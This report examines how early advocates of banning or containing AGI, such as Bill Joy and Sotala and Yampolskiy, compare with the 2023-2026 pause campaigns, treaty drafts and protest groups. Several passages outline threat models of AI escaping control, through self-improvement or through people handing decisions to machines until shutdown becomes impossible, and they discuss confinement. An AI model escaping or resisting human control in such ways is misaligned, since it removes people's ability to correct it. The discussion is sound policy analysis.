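# How Early Advocates of Restricting AGI Were Judged After the 2023 Pause Campaigns

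## The early proposals and the pause campaigns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at or above human level across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. Before 2015, AGI was hypothetical and the literature on it was small. A few writers argued that it should not be built, or should be built only under strict limits. They proposed outlawing the research, restricting computer hardware, or keeping the finished system in isolation. In this report, "restriction advocates" means people who argued before 2015 for halting, banning, limiting or physically containing AGI.

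Most people who studied the risks of AI at that time rejected the broad versions of these proposals. Then, from March 2023, open letters and protest groups called for a pause or a stop, and some of the best-known researchers and executives in the field began to warn of extinction. Whether the early writers had been right depends in large part on which of their claims is being judged.

### Opinion before 2015

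In *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville collected the proposals that others had made for dealing with AGI. The survey began as a technical report, and the journal *Physica Scripta* published a later version (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015) online in December 2014. That timing makes the survey a convenient record of opinion at the end of the period.

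They took the danger seriously and described two routes to it. Firms and governments might hand over one decision after another because machines do the work better or more cheaply, until people could no longer take the decisions back. Or AGIs might quickly become far more numerous or intelligent, for example by improving their own software. On either route, a powerful system's indifference to human survival could be enough, even without malice.

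This was a minority view. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought regulation unlikely in the near future because, they reported, mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had found overall scepticism about the risk, though its members thought more research worthwhile. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the subject an "imprudent pastime" because it drew attention away from more immediate threats. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that anyone who ignored the risk completely had to be confident that AGI is very remote, that it carries no major risk, that nobody can do useful work on it yet, or that the destruction of humanity would not matter.

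They sorted the possible responses into three classes:

- Societal measures are what governments, funders and whole populations might do. The class runs from doing nothing, through legal arrangements for living alongside AGIs, regulation of research and the enhancement of human abilities, to giving up the research.
- External constraints are limits that people impose on a system from outside, to reduce the damage it can do.
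- Internal design means building the system so that its own goals and structure keep it safe. One example is value learning, in which an AGI would learn what people care about and adopt it.

Relinquishment, one of the societal measures, means giving up the development of a dangerous technology, including the pursuit of some knowledge. The term comes from a much-discussed 2000 essay by Bill Joy. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought relinquishment might be the oldest response, since the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had already called for "war to the death" against machines. Confinement, also called boxing, is an external constraint in which operators keep an AI system isolated, with limited contact with the outside world. Sotala and Yampolskiy ruled out relinquishment. They counted confinement among the more promising measures for the medium term, though not against a superintelligence (an AI system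 that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual field).

They noted that most writers rejected broad relinquishment, and they also concluded that such proposals were not "a viable class". Their reasons were that nobody had ever permanently relinquished a general, multi-use technology similar to AGI, and that they saw no theoretical reason to believe relinquishment would work in the future.

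Both reasons concern feasibility. Neither shows that AGI is less dangerous, or that a world without it would be worse than a world with it. The second is also weaker than it may look, because the fact that nobody had supplied a good argument doesn't show that none exists.

Sotala and Yampolskiy's case against relinquishment depends more on a remark they make before giving the two reasons, that it has many of the problems of regulation, "but to a greater extent". They had already described those problems at length. A single country that refused to cooperate might bring on the catastrophe. The first country to build AGI could gain an immense economic and military advantage, so one country's restraint might encourage another to hurry. Developers who thought the fears overblown might follow only the letter of a rule. There was no agreed line between AGI and narrow AI, meaning systems that perform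 well only in particular domains. Several authors also thought AGI would be much easier to develop in secret than nuclear weapons. Sotala and Yampolskiy were less sure of this, because cutting-edge research tends to need large investments that inspectors might notice. Much of the later case for a pause depends on inspectors being able to detect such investments.

In spite of all this, the two authors were "generally supportive" of regulation, because they regarded an AGI arms race as one of the worst possible outcomes. What they filed under regulation could be severe. It included review boards with the power to ban a project and a proposed treaty under which states might temporarily prohibit research once experts agreed that there was reasonable concern. It also included what Nick Bostrom called differential technological progress, now more often differential technological development: slowing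 dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, instead of halting a whole field. Ray Kurzweil had offered another middle course, fine-grained relinquishment, which gives up only specific dangerous uses or lines of work within a technology. So a temporary halt was not what the survey's authors dismissed in 2014. They dismissed abandonment. (The boundary is untidy, since they discussed one ban that might last only until its proposers' worries had been resolved under relinquishment.)

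The survey's account warrants some caution. "Most writers" means most writers on AGI risk, and the survey gives no count. Yampolskiy had himself proposed both confinement methods and review boards. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the most influential book on the subject, appeared in 2014, too late for the survey to cover it properly.

### What the campaigns asked for

The campaigns began with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than 30,000 people eventually signed it. The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier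 that month. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include all the key actors. If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium. Developers and outside experts were to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols, which would be independently audited.

This is a pause in the narrow sense, a temporary halt to a defined kind of AI development, and the signatories said explicitly that they did not mean AI development in general. It was less clear how anyone would recognise a system "more powerful than GPT-4" before training it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a rough proxy for the power of the resulting system. This is the idea behind a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal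 duties or limits apply to a model. It partly answers the old complaint that nobody can say where AGI begins, because a regulator can count operations without defining intelligence.

The staff also cited as a precedent the Asilomar conference of 1975, where scientists who had halted recombinant DNA experiments agreed on rules for resuming them. The letter itself cites human cloning and human germline modification as things that society has held back. These are decent precedents for a pause, but they do not answer the objection of 2014, which was about permanently giving up a general-purpose technology. Cloning is a single technique, and the Asilomar scientists resumed their experiments.

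No pause followed. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said six months after the letter that he had never expected an immediate one. His main aim had been to make people feel safe asking whether development should continue at full speed, when many feared being branded "Luddite scaremongers". The successes he cited were hearings in the US Senate, a coming international summit in Britain and a poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause, but he complained that the United States still had no AI regulation.

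This is an organiser's account of a request that had already failed, and it only partly matches the record. In March 2023 his staff wrote that their "central hope" was for the competing companies to stop and coordinate. They also wrote that the proposal could help to channel political will, so the second aim was there from the start. It is hard to say how much of the new attention came from the letter and how much from GPT-4 itself. There is little doubt that the request failed. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) reported that Silicon Valley did not heed the call.

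Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the request too small. He had spent much of his career on how to build a safe AGI, and had concluded that nobody was close to knowing how. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for TIME, Yudkowsky (2023) granted that six months would be better than nothing but said he had not signed because the letter understated how serious the situation was. According to long extracts in an Effective Altruism Forum post of the same title, he wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large computing clusters, track every graphics processor sold, and cap the computation allowed in training, lowering the cap as algorithms grew more efficient. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike, even at some risk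 of war.

The statement of 30 May 2023 was very modest by comparison. Nearly its whole text was the claim that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). All five are mainstream figures, a term that covers leading AI researchers, heads of major AI companies, senior officials and public figures of comparable standing. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) reported that the organisers wanted to "open up discussion". The signatories did not ask anyone to stop training AI systems, and an executive could sign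 without changing his company's plans.

PauseAI turned the letter's request into an ongoing campaign. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Joep Meindertsma founded the group in Utrecht in May 2023, that he took its name from the letter, and that the Future of Life Institute is now its largest single funder. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, and later at the Bletchley Park summit and OpenAI's headquarters.

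PauseAI's demands are much more detailed than the letter's and have no six-month limit. In a proposal dated October 2024, the group asks for a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency that would approve large training runs and new deployments (PauseAI, 2024). General systems more powerful than GPT-4 would be banned until developers could guarantee their safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, or if its developers expected its capabilities to exceed GPT-4's. Narrow systems, such as those that recognise cancers in images, would be exempt. Inspectors would rely on chip tracking, energy monitoring and whistleblowers, and the group argues that oversight is possible because so few firms make the chips.

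PauseAI concedes that counting chips may not always work, because it would no longer detect the training of a dangerous model if that cost only a few thousand dollars. In that case, its campaigners would consider limits on publishing new training algorithms and on improving hardware. They also accept that the pause should never end if nobody solves the safety problem. These positions go well beyond a six-month halt and bring the proposal closer to relinquishment.

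In its proposal, Stop AI demands that governments permanently ban AGI, which it defines as smarter-than-human AI (closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the sense above). Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded the group in 2024 after a dispute within PauseAI over tactics. They favoured civil disobedience that broke the law, and Holly Elmore, who leads the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out". A co-organiser wrote in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* that activists would block the company's gate, go to jail, and return on release. He thought that a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres, but no evidence so far supports this claim. The group says that it removed both founders in 2025.

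In April 2026 a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house. He had posted on PauseAI's public server and, briefly, on Stop AI's forum. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of both groups, argued to Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against conflating violent groups with people who ask for regulation or a pause. If Weiss-Blatt is right, people who warn of extinction have reason to choose their words carefully, but her argument doesn't bear on whether their warnings are accurate.

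### Three claims to keep apart

Judgments of these advocates, early or late, can concern three claims. The first is that AGI or superintelligence could cause a catastrophe on the scale its critics describe. The second is that restriction is the right response, and better than alternatives such as faster safety research. The third is that restriction can work, meaning that states or companies could agree on it, detect violations and keep it up for long enough.

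People accept these claims in different combinations. Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted the first but denied the last in the case of relinquishment. Signatories of the May 2023 statement endorsed the first and left the other two open. One commenter on the forum post about *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was "genuinely frightened of AGI" and supported treaties, but called bombing Chinese data centres to enforce restrictions suicidal.

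Competing companies did not stop when asked to pause for six months. This is fair evidence against voluntary restraint under those conditions, but it does not test a treaty with inspections, and it is not evidence for or against the danger of AGI. The word "vindicated" is therefore useful only when the claim is specified, since a writer may be vindicated on the danger but not on the remedy.

A judgement of the danger from AGI should rest on evidence about how fast AI is advancing, not on how many people later came to agree that it was dangerous. In 2014 mainstream academic opinion held that AGI was no serious threat, but by mid-2023 two of the most cited computer scientists in the world were ranking its danger alongside nuclear war. If standing and numbers settled the matter, the danger would have become real between those years, even though AGI still did not exist. What had changed was the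 evidence about the speed of AI progress. Similarly, even if two-thirds of Americans want a pause, as Tegmark's poll suggested, it doesn't follow that a pause would hold.

Two of the early figures are poor fits for the label "restriction advocate". Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, predicted that the dispute over building AGI would end in war, but Sotala and Yampolskiy also list him among those who thought that humanity's destruction by AGIs might not matter, since more intelligent beings would replace humans. James Barrat, a documentary film-maker, wrote *Our Final Invention* (2013) mainly to warn general readers of the danger. If events have borne out his warning, that supports the first claim, but he should not automatically get credit for the other two.

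## Whom the pause campaigns named as forerunners

If the pause campaigners took their ideas from the early restriction advocates, they might be expected to cite those advocates. This can be checked in three documents, whose demands range from mild to very severe. In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause. A week later, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite moratorium in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. The third document is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky leads research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calls for a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades.

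The early figures to look for are Joy, de Garis, Barrat, Yampolskiy, Anthony Berglas and Bill McKibben. Berglas wanted limits on computer hardware. McKibben, an environmental writer, argued in *Enough* (2003) against engineering the human germline and extended the argument to intelligent machines.

Five better-known people serve as a comparison. Alan Turing, the cyberneticist Norbert Wiener and the statistician I. J. Good all raised the possibility of machines escaping human control in the 1950s and 1960s. Bostrom and Russell are academics who have written about the same danger more recently. If campaigners were avoiding the restriction advocates in particular, they could still have cited Turing or Wiener.

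| Name | Future of Life Institute (open letter) | *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Joy | No | No | No |
| Hugo de Garis | No | No | No |
| James Barrat | No | No | No |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Signed, not cited | No | No |
| Anthony Berglas | No | No | No |
| Bill McKibben | No | No | No |
| Alan Turing | Only in the name of a prize and a book title | No | Only in the name of a prize |
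| Norbert Wiener | No | No | No |
| I. J. Good | No | No | No |
| Nick Bostrom | Cited | No | Cited as a co-author |
| Stuart Russell | Cited, and signed | No | No |

The signatures in the table come from the institute's own selection of prominent signatories, so other early figures may also have signed. Russell is absent from the last column partly because of citation formatting. Scher and colleagues cite an article in *Science* that he co-wrote, but "et al." replaces his name.

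### What the campaigners cited

None of the three documents cites any of the six early advocates. They don't cite Turing, Wiener or Good either.

The institute's staff chose recent researchers and the companies they wanted to restrain as their authorities. The letter's main footnote lists twelve works to support the claim that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". The oldest is Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, in a 2016 edition of the 2014 book, and the rest date from 2017 to 2023. The works cover several kinds of harm, including the effects of language models on the labour market and the possibility that an AI system would seek power. The staff also quoted OpenAI's statement that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit the growth of computation. They replied, "We agree. That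 point is now." Another footnote cites press interviews in which Altman and Hassabis acknowledged the risks.

Older traditions appear only among the signatures. Yampolskiy is listed as "Professor", without a university. George Dyson, a historian of technology, is listed as author of *Darwin Among the Machines* (1997), a title he took from Samuel Butler. Neither signature can easily be called an acknowledgement of a forerunner.

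Yudkowsky names nobody from the table, and the only earlier campaigner in his article is himself. He writes that he has spent 20 years urging people in the industry to take the danger seriously. He also says, without naming anyone, that fifty years earlier most people aware of these issues would have endorsed the rule that people should stop casually owning and using an AI system if it speaks fluently, says it is self-aware and demands human rights.

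MIRI's draft treaty is the most informative case because it has 87 references, 71 of them dated 2024 or 2025. The oldest is a February 2015 blog post by Altman, the head of one of the companies whose work the treaty would halt, in which he called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Scher and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on AI races, co-written by Bostrom, to explain why companies that fear a catastrophe keep going anyway. They do not cite Sotala and Yampolskiy's 2013 survey or Yudkowsky's early work, and the oldest piece by Yudkowsky in their list dates from June 2022.

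These documents come from only two organisations. PauseAI's campaigners, for example, may have a different sense of their own history.

### The precedents they chose

The campaigners mostly cited historical cases in which people had restrained some other technology. The Future of Life Institute's letter named human cloning, germline modification, gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a virus more transmissible or more harmful) and eugenics.

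Some of these examples are better precedents than others. Eugenics, a social programme that governments practised and later abandoned, has little in common with a pause on an industry. The US government stopped funding certain gain-of-function experiments in 2014 and lifted that pause three years later, which is a fair precedent for a temporary halt but not for a lasting one. Cloning and germline modification are better examples of lasting restraint, but neither offered companies anything like the profits that AI does, and most people found them repugnant. McKibben had used germline engineering as his main case for saying "enough" twenty years earlier, though the institute's staff did not mention him.

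They also claimed "ample legal precedent" for requiring AI systems to be safe beyond a reasonable doubt. Their example was the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, under which systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". This is weak support because the principles are not binding, and a system could easily pose no unreasonable risk without being safe beyond a reasonable doubt.

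In the letter, "Asilomar" refers to the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference the institute organised in 2017, not to the 1975 Asilomar meeting on recombinant DNA. The institute's staff cited the 1975 meeting elsewhere, and it appears again in MIRI's draft.

Yudkowsky gives no precedents. This fits his argument that superhuman AI differs from the challenges humanity has overcome, because people would not survive a first failure and so could not learn from it. He uses comparisons instead, such as the eleventh century trying to fight the twenty-first.

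Scher and colleagues take the opposite approach and discuss precedents for almost every article of their draft, most of them from arms control. Their preamble follows that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties. They cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for numerical limits on training. Because their limit would fall below the scale of some existing models, they also cite two treaties that required cuts to existing arsenals. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 forced the naval powers to scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 led the United States and the Soviet Union to phase out more than four thousand warheads each. They borrow short-notice inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention.

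Scher and colleagues write that a precedent shows governments can put such a plan into effect, but doesn't show that the plan will work. They credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. They think a single superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a treaty that worked only as well as the most successful nuclear agreement would have failed. They therefore ask for a stronger commitment, under which parties must help, or at least not impede, one another's reasonable efforts to stop development anywhere.

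The nuclear treaties also restricted weapons that already existed. Scher and colleagues cite the protocol on blinding laser weapons as an example of states banning a technology in advance, but they concede that it does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. It also covers a narrow class of weapon that armies could do without.

None of these cases fully answers the 2013 survey's objection that nobody had ever permanently relinquished a general, multi-use technology. Warships, missiles and chemical weapons are too specific, though cryptography comes closer. Scher and colleagues report that the US government used its arms-export rules to hold back private development and use of cryptographic techniques, but only until 1996. This shows that a state can slow a general-purpose technology for a long time, but also that it may give up.

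Civil nuclear power is the best match. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, and countries accept inspection in return for keeping the benefits. The draft treaty would similarly let people keep using existing AI systems under supervision. Scher and colleagues want to stop progress beyond a certain level but leave most uses of AI alone, so the survey's objection has less force against them than against Joy.

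Controlling research is harder than controlling equipment, and the precedents are less reassuring. One is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private hands. The Supreme Court has not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, before the Court could rule.

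Another forerunner is the Asilomar meeting of 1975. Scher and colleagues use it as evidence that scientists may voluntarily agree not to do some kinds of research. The resulting guidelines ruled out certain experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. This use of Asilomar is more modest and more defensible than treating it as a model for halting a field. But the molecular biologists of 1975 were a small community with little money at stake. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the leading AI conferences at about 70,000.

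By late 2025, Yudkowsky's colleagues had cited the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents for enforcement. Yudkowsky had offered no precedent in 2023, when he wrote that states should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The June 2025 strikes show that governments will use force to stop a technology they fear. However, Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, so the strikes are little guide to what would happen if the data centre were in Russia.

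### Why the early advocates are missing

MIRI as an institution must have known about the early advocates, because a survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy that came out of the institute discussed both Joy and de Garis at length. Some of the people who wrote its 2025 draft may never have read that survey. There is less evidence that the Future of Life Institute's staff knew the history. Yampolskiy signed their letter and certainly knew the literature, but his signature does not show that the people who wrote the letter did.

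Perhaps they preferred sources with better credentials. Bostrom was at Oxford and Russell at Berkeley, whereas Barrat made documentaries. But this would explain only part of the pattern. The letter's footnote includes *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by Brian Christian, a popular writer like Barrat, and a preference for credentials would not explain why they left out Turing.

It is harder to tell whether campaigners left out Joy and de Garis for fear of being associated with them. Joy had a reputation for pessimism, and de Garis had predicted a war over AGI in which billions would die, so a campaigner who wanted to look reasonable had grounds for omitting both. However, the Future of Life Institute willingly displayed Yampolskiy's name, and Scher and colleagues suggest in a footnote that governments might explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.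 People willing to print that were probably not worried that mentioning Joy would make them look extreme. They may still have had doubts about de Garis, and the documents do not rule this out.

A simpler explanation is that the campaigners cited recent work and ignored nearly everything older. This would explain why they left out Turing, Wiener and Good as well as Joy and Berglas, and why MIRI's draft omitted Yudkowsky's own early papers. It also fits the way the letter used citations. The letter cited research to support the claim that AI is dangerous, and in 2023 evidence about GPT-4 was far more useful for that purpose than an essay from 2000. It cited precedents to support the claim that restriction can work. It cited no one for the claim that restriction was needed, although the early advocates would have been the natural people to cite there.

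Tactics may have mattered too. The letter's appeal rested on the urgency of what had happened in "recent months". Naming people who had sounded the alarm for decades would have invited the reply that such warnings recur and nothing happens. This is a poor reply to Joy or Barrat, because they were warning about machines that nobody had yet built, so the absence of a catastrophe by 2023 could not refute them. But it is easy to make, and campaigners may have wanted to avoid it. Yudkowsky evidently did not mind, since he stressed how long he had been trying.

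The campaigners may still have arrived at restriction independently. Yudkowsky reports that some people outside the industry, on first hearing about the risk of extinction, respond, "maybe we should not build AGI, then." If newcomers think of the idea so readily, the campaigners need not have learned it from Joy. The focus on hardware could also have arisen twice. Berglas had proposed limiting hardware years before, but Scher and colleagues justify their chip controls by pointing out that frontier training now requires thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which anyone who followed the industry in 2025 could see.

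None of this rules out influence. In 2000, Joy had pointed to the biological and chemical weapons conventions as models for relinquishment, and Scher and colleagues draw heavily on the Chemical Weapons Convention. They may have picked up the approach from people who had read him, or they may have looked for treaties that ban dangerous things, of which there are few. The published texts would look the same in either case, so the missing footnote doesn't settle the question. Interviews with the drafters or their early notes might show which happened.

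## Bill Joy and relinquishment

The best-known early call to give up dangerous technologies came from Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. He had been the main designer of Berkeley Unix and had helped develop Java. In his April 2000 *Wired* article, *Why the future doesn't need us*, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could lead to human extinction, and that people should relinquish the most dangerous parts of them.

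Joy dated his unease to a conversation in the autumn of 1998 with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to merge with intelligent machines. After reading part of Kurzweil's forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Joy felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. In October 1999 he gave an early version of his case in a short talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which later printed it as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He predicted that computers would be a million times more powerful by 2029 and that artificial intelligence might exceed human intelligence within a century, and he warned that small groups could misuse the new technologies. But he asked only for a discussion of "what we want to become", and did not call for giving anything up until six months after the talk, in *Wired*.

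### The argument of the essay

Joy's argument begins with computing power. He had designed microprocessors, and until 1999 he expected Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, to reach physical limits around 2010. Advances in molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as circuit elements, persuaded him that progress would continue for another 30 years. Joy wrote that by 2030 people would probably be able to build machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which implies a doubling about every 18 months. He took this to be human-level computing power and concluded that an intelligent robot might be possible by then.

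This step in Joy's argument is one of the weaker ones, because it accounts for the hardware but more or less takes the software for granted. Joy knew how hard software was after twenty years of trying to make computers reliable, and he thought they were "not nearly there yet". He concluded that people overestimate their design abilities, so a future full of powerful machines would probably turn out worse than enthusiasts imagined.

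He then argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than earlier technologies mainly because their products could self-replicate. A bomb explodes once, but "one bot can become many". With genetic engineering, someone could make a plague that killed selectively. Joy used "nanotechnology" to mean "assemblers", the molecular machines that Eric Drexler had imagined in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which would build almost any product cheaply. Assemblers that escaped and copied themselves might outcompete living things and reduce the biosphere to dust, a possibility known as "gray goo". An intelligent robot that could make improved copies of itself would start a new species. To show what might follow, Joy quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec on the marsupials of South America, which were nearly all wiped out within a few thousand years after placental mammals arrived from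 the north.

Joy also thought these technologies would be much easier to obtain than twentieth-century weapons. Nuclear weapons had required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes had usually required large-scale activities. He wrote that knowledge alone would be enough to use the new technologies. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to give extreme individuals a power that only states had held.

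Joy thought competition made this worse. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and "there is no profit in publicizing the dangers." His main historical example was the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. Its physicists started work because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany surrendered, probably because the project had so much momentum. Joy feared that commercial habit could create similar momentum without an enemy. He also thought the breakthrough to uncontrolled self-replication might come suddenly, leaving no time for debate.

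Before proposing relinquishment, Joy rejected two other remedies. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the danger might follow those who left. Defensive shields, such as the artificial immune system that Drexler had proposed against rogue assemblers, might themselves attack the biosphere. Joy extended his objection to shields to defences against robots and engineered diseases in only two sentences, which is too little argument. Vaccines and disease surveillance are also defences, and their side effects are far less dangerous than a pandemic. Six years later, Joy was helping to raise money for such defences.

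Joy's essay includes a long quotation, which he found in Kurzweil's book, about a danger that doesn't depend on self-replication. In it, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until switching them off "would amount to suicide". The writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in this reasoning. Sotala and Yampolskiy later described much the same route to catastrophe. The quoted passage fits the AI systems of the 2020s better than anything else in the essay, but Joy did little to develop it and based his case for a remedy mainly on self-replication.

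### What relinquishment would have required

Joy defined relinquishment as limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous, "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This is more radical than a ban on weapons because it would reach into basic research. But Joy never said which kinds of knowledge he meant. They could be a short list or much of modern biology and computer science. When Reiss (2003), in *Hope Is a Lousy Defense*, asked him about this, Joy replied that the essay wouldn't have been as striking if he had proposed a set of solutions. He may well have been right, but leaving them out also made his proposal much harder to assess.

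Joy's example was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which was followed by conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. Biological weapons take enormous effort to create but are then easy for others to copy, so a country may be safer if it never creates them. This is a good argument, and it also applies to AI, because a trained model costs a great deal to produce and very little to copy.

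But the biological convention is a poor model for enforcement. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Joy's other precedents are no more encouraging. He admired the American plan of 1946 to put nuclear work under an international agency, but the United Nations never adopted it. The US Senate had also rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests shortly before Joy's essay appeared.

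Joy thought verification would be difficult but possible. He wrote that it would be hardest where inspectors struggled to tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and the new technologies had no clear division between civilian and military uses. He expected enforcement to require a system like the one for biological weapons but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would need new protection for their intellectual property before they would accept so much transparency, and many people would resist the loss of privacy. Scientists and engineers would also adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

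The premise that makes Joy's danger so alarming also makes his remedy hard to enforce, a problem he did not resolve. If knowledge alone is enough to build a weapon of mass destruction, inspectors would have to watch everyone who might have that knowledge. Inspection is much easier if builders need a large facility, but then there is less to fear from a lone individual.

### The first replies

Salon (2000) reported in April that Joy was on a "crusade" to slow the technological race. In *Rants & Raves* (2000), its July letters page, *Wired* described an "overwhelming outpouring of intelligence and energy" from readers of the essay. The blogger Nikola Danaylov recalled in *Bill Joy At TED* (2010) that critics had called Joy a Luddite and linked him to Kaczynski. Joy had written that he was no Luddite, and he later complained that people who read the essay on the web could not easily tell his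 own words from Kaczynski's. His decision to quote Kaczynski has no bearing on whether his argument was sound.

The better critics mostly attacked Joy's remedy. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from May 2000, the philosopher Max More asked how anyone could stop every company, government and hidden group from working on these technologies. States had failed to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, which are relatively easy to detect. More called voluntary relinquishment "a utopian fantasy" and enforced relinquishment a "frightening dystopia".

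There are positions between these two. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into chemical plants without requiring a police state. Nuclear controls have partly worked, since only nine countries have the bomb and many more could have built it. More's objection is still strong against the kind of technology Joy described, which any small group could develop from public knowledge, but it is much weaker when a technology depends on equipment that few firms can make.

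Kurzweil replied repeatedly. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), he argued that development of these technologies was inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange in MIT Technology Review, he called relinquishing technological advancement "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". Joy had not asked countries to give up technological progress in general, though the phrase fairly describes what would happen to one that did. The argument also shows why a country might not want to relinquish a technology alone, but it is much less persuasive against several countries doing so together.

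Kurzweil thought that "relinquishment at the right level" should be part of the ethical response, according to an excerpt in the Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*. His example was a guideline from the institute, founded by Drexler, that nanotechnologists should agree not to develop physical entities that could replicate in a natural environment. He also endorsed a ban on replicators that carry the code for their own replication. Replicators would instead have to fetch the code from a secure central server, so that an operator could stop them by withholding it.

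Researchers can tell whether they are following a narrow rule like this, and they have less reason to cheat because they give up little by following it. But it works much better against accidents than against malice, since someone who wants to release a plague won't follow a professional guideline. Kurzweil's claim that development is inevitable is also a problem for his own proposal. If nobody can stop people from pursuing profitable technologies, some of them will presumably break the narrow rules too when that is profitable.

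It is also unclear what fine-grained relinquishment would mean for AGI. The approach suits a technology with separable applications much better than a general-purpose one. A nanotechnologist can decline to build a device that replicates outdoors, but a developer training a general AI system cannot so easily leave out the dangerous part, because the abilities that help a model repair software also help it find weaknesses. Developers can forbid particular uses without removing the capability.

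Joy and Kurzweil were closer in their views than their debate suggests. By early 2006 they had written an article together for *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. This was relinquishment by any definition, and it was fine-grained, since they wanted scientists to withhold one specific piece of knowledge.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In excerpts in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he pointed out that people still cannot say whether cars have been good or bad on balance, yet Joy wanted them to judge technologies in advance. This is a serious problem for weighing ordinary harms and benefits. But Joy was worried about extinction, and people can decide not to risk extinction without knowing whether a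 technology would otherwise do more good than harm. If people are as bad at foreseeing consequences as Dertouzos believed, there is also reason to doubt assurances of safety.

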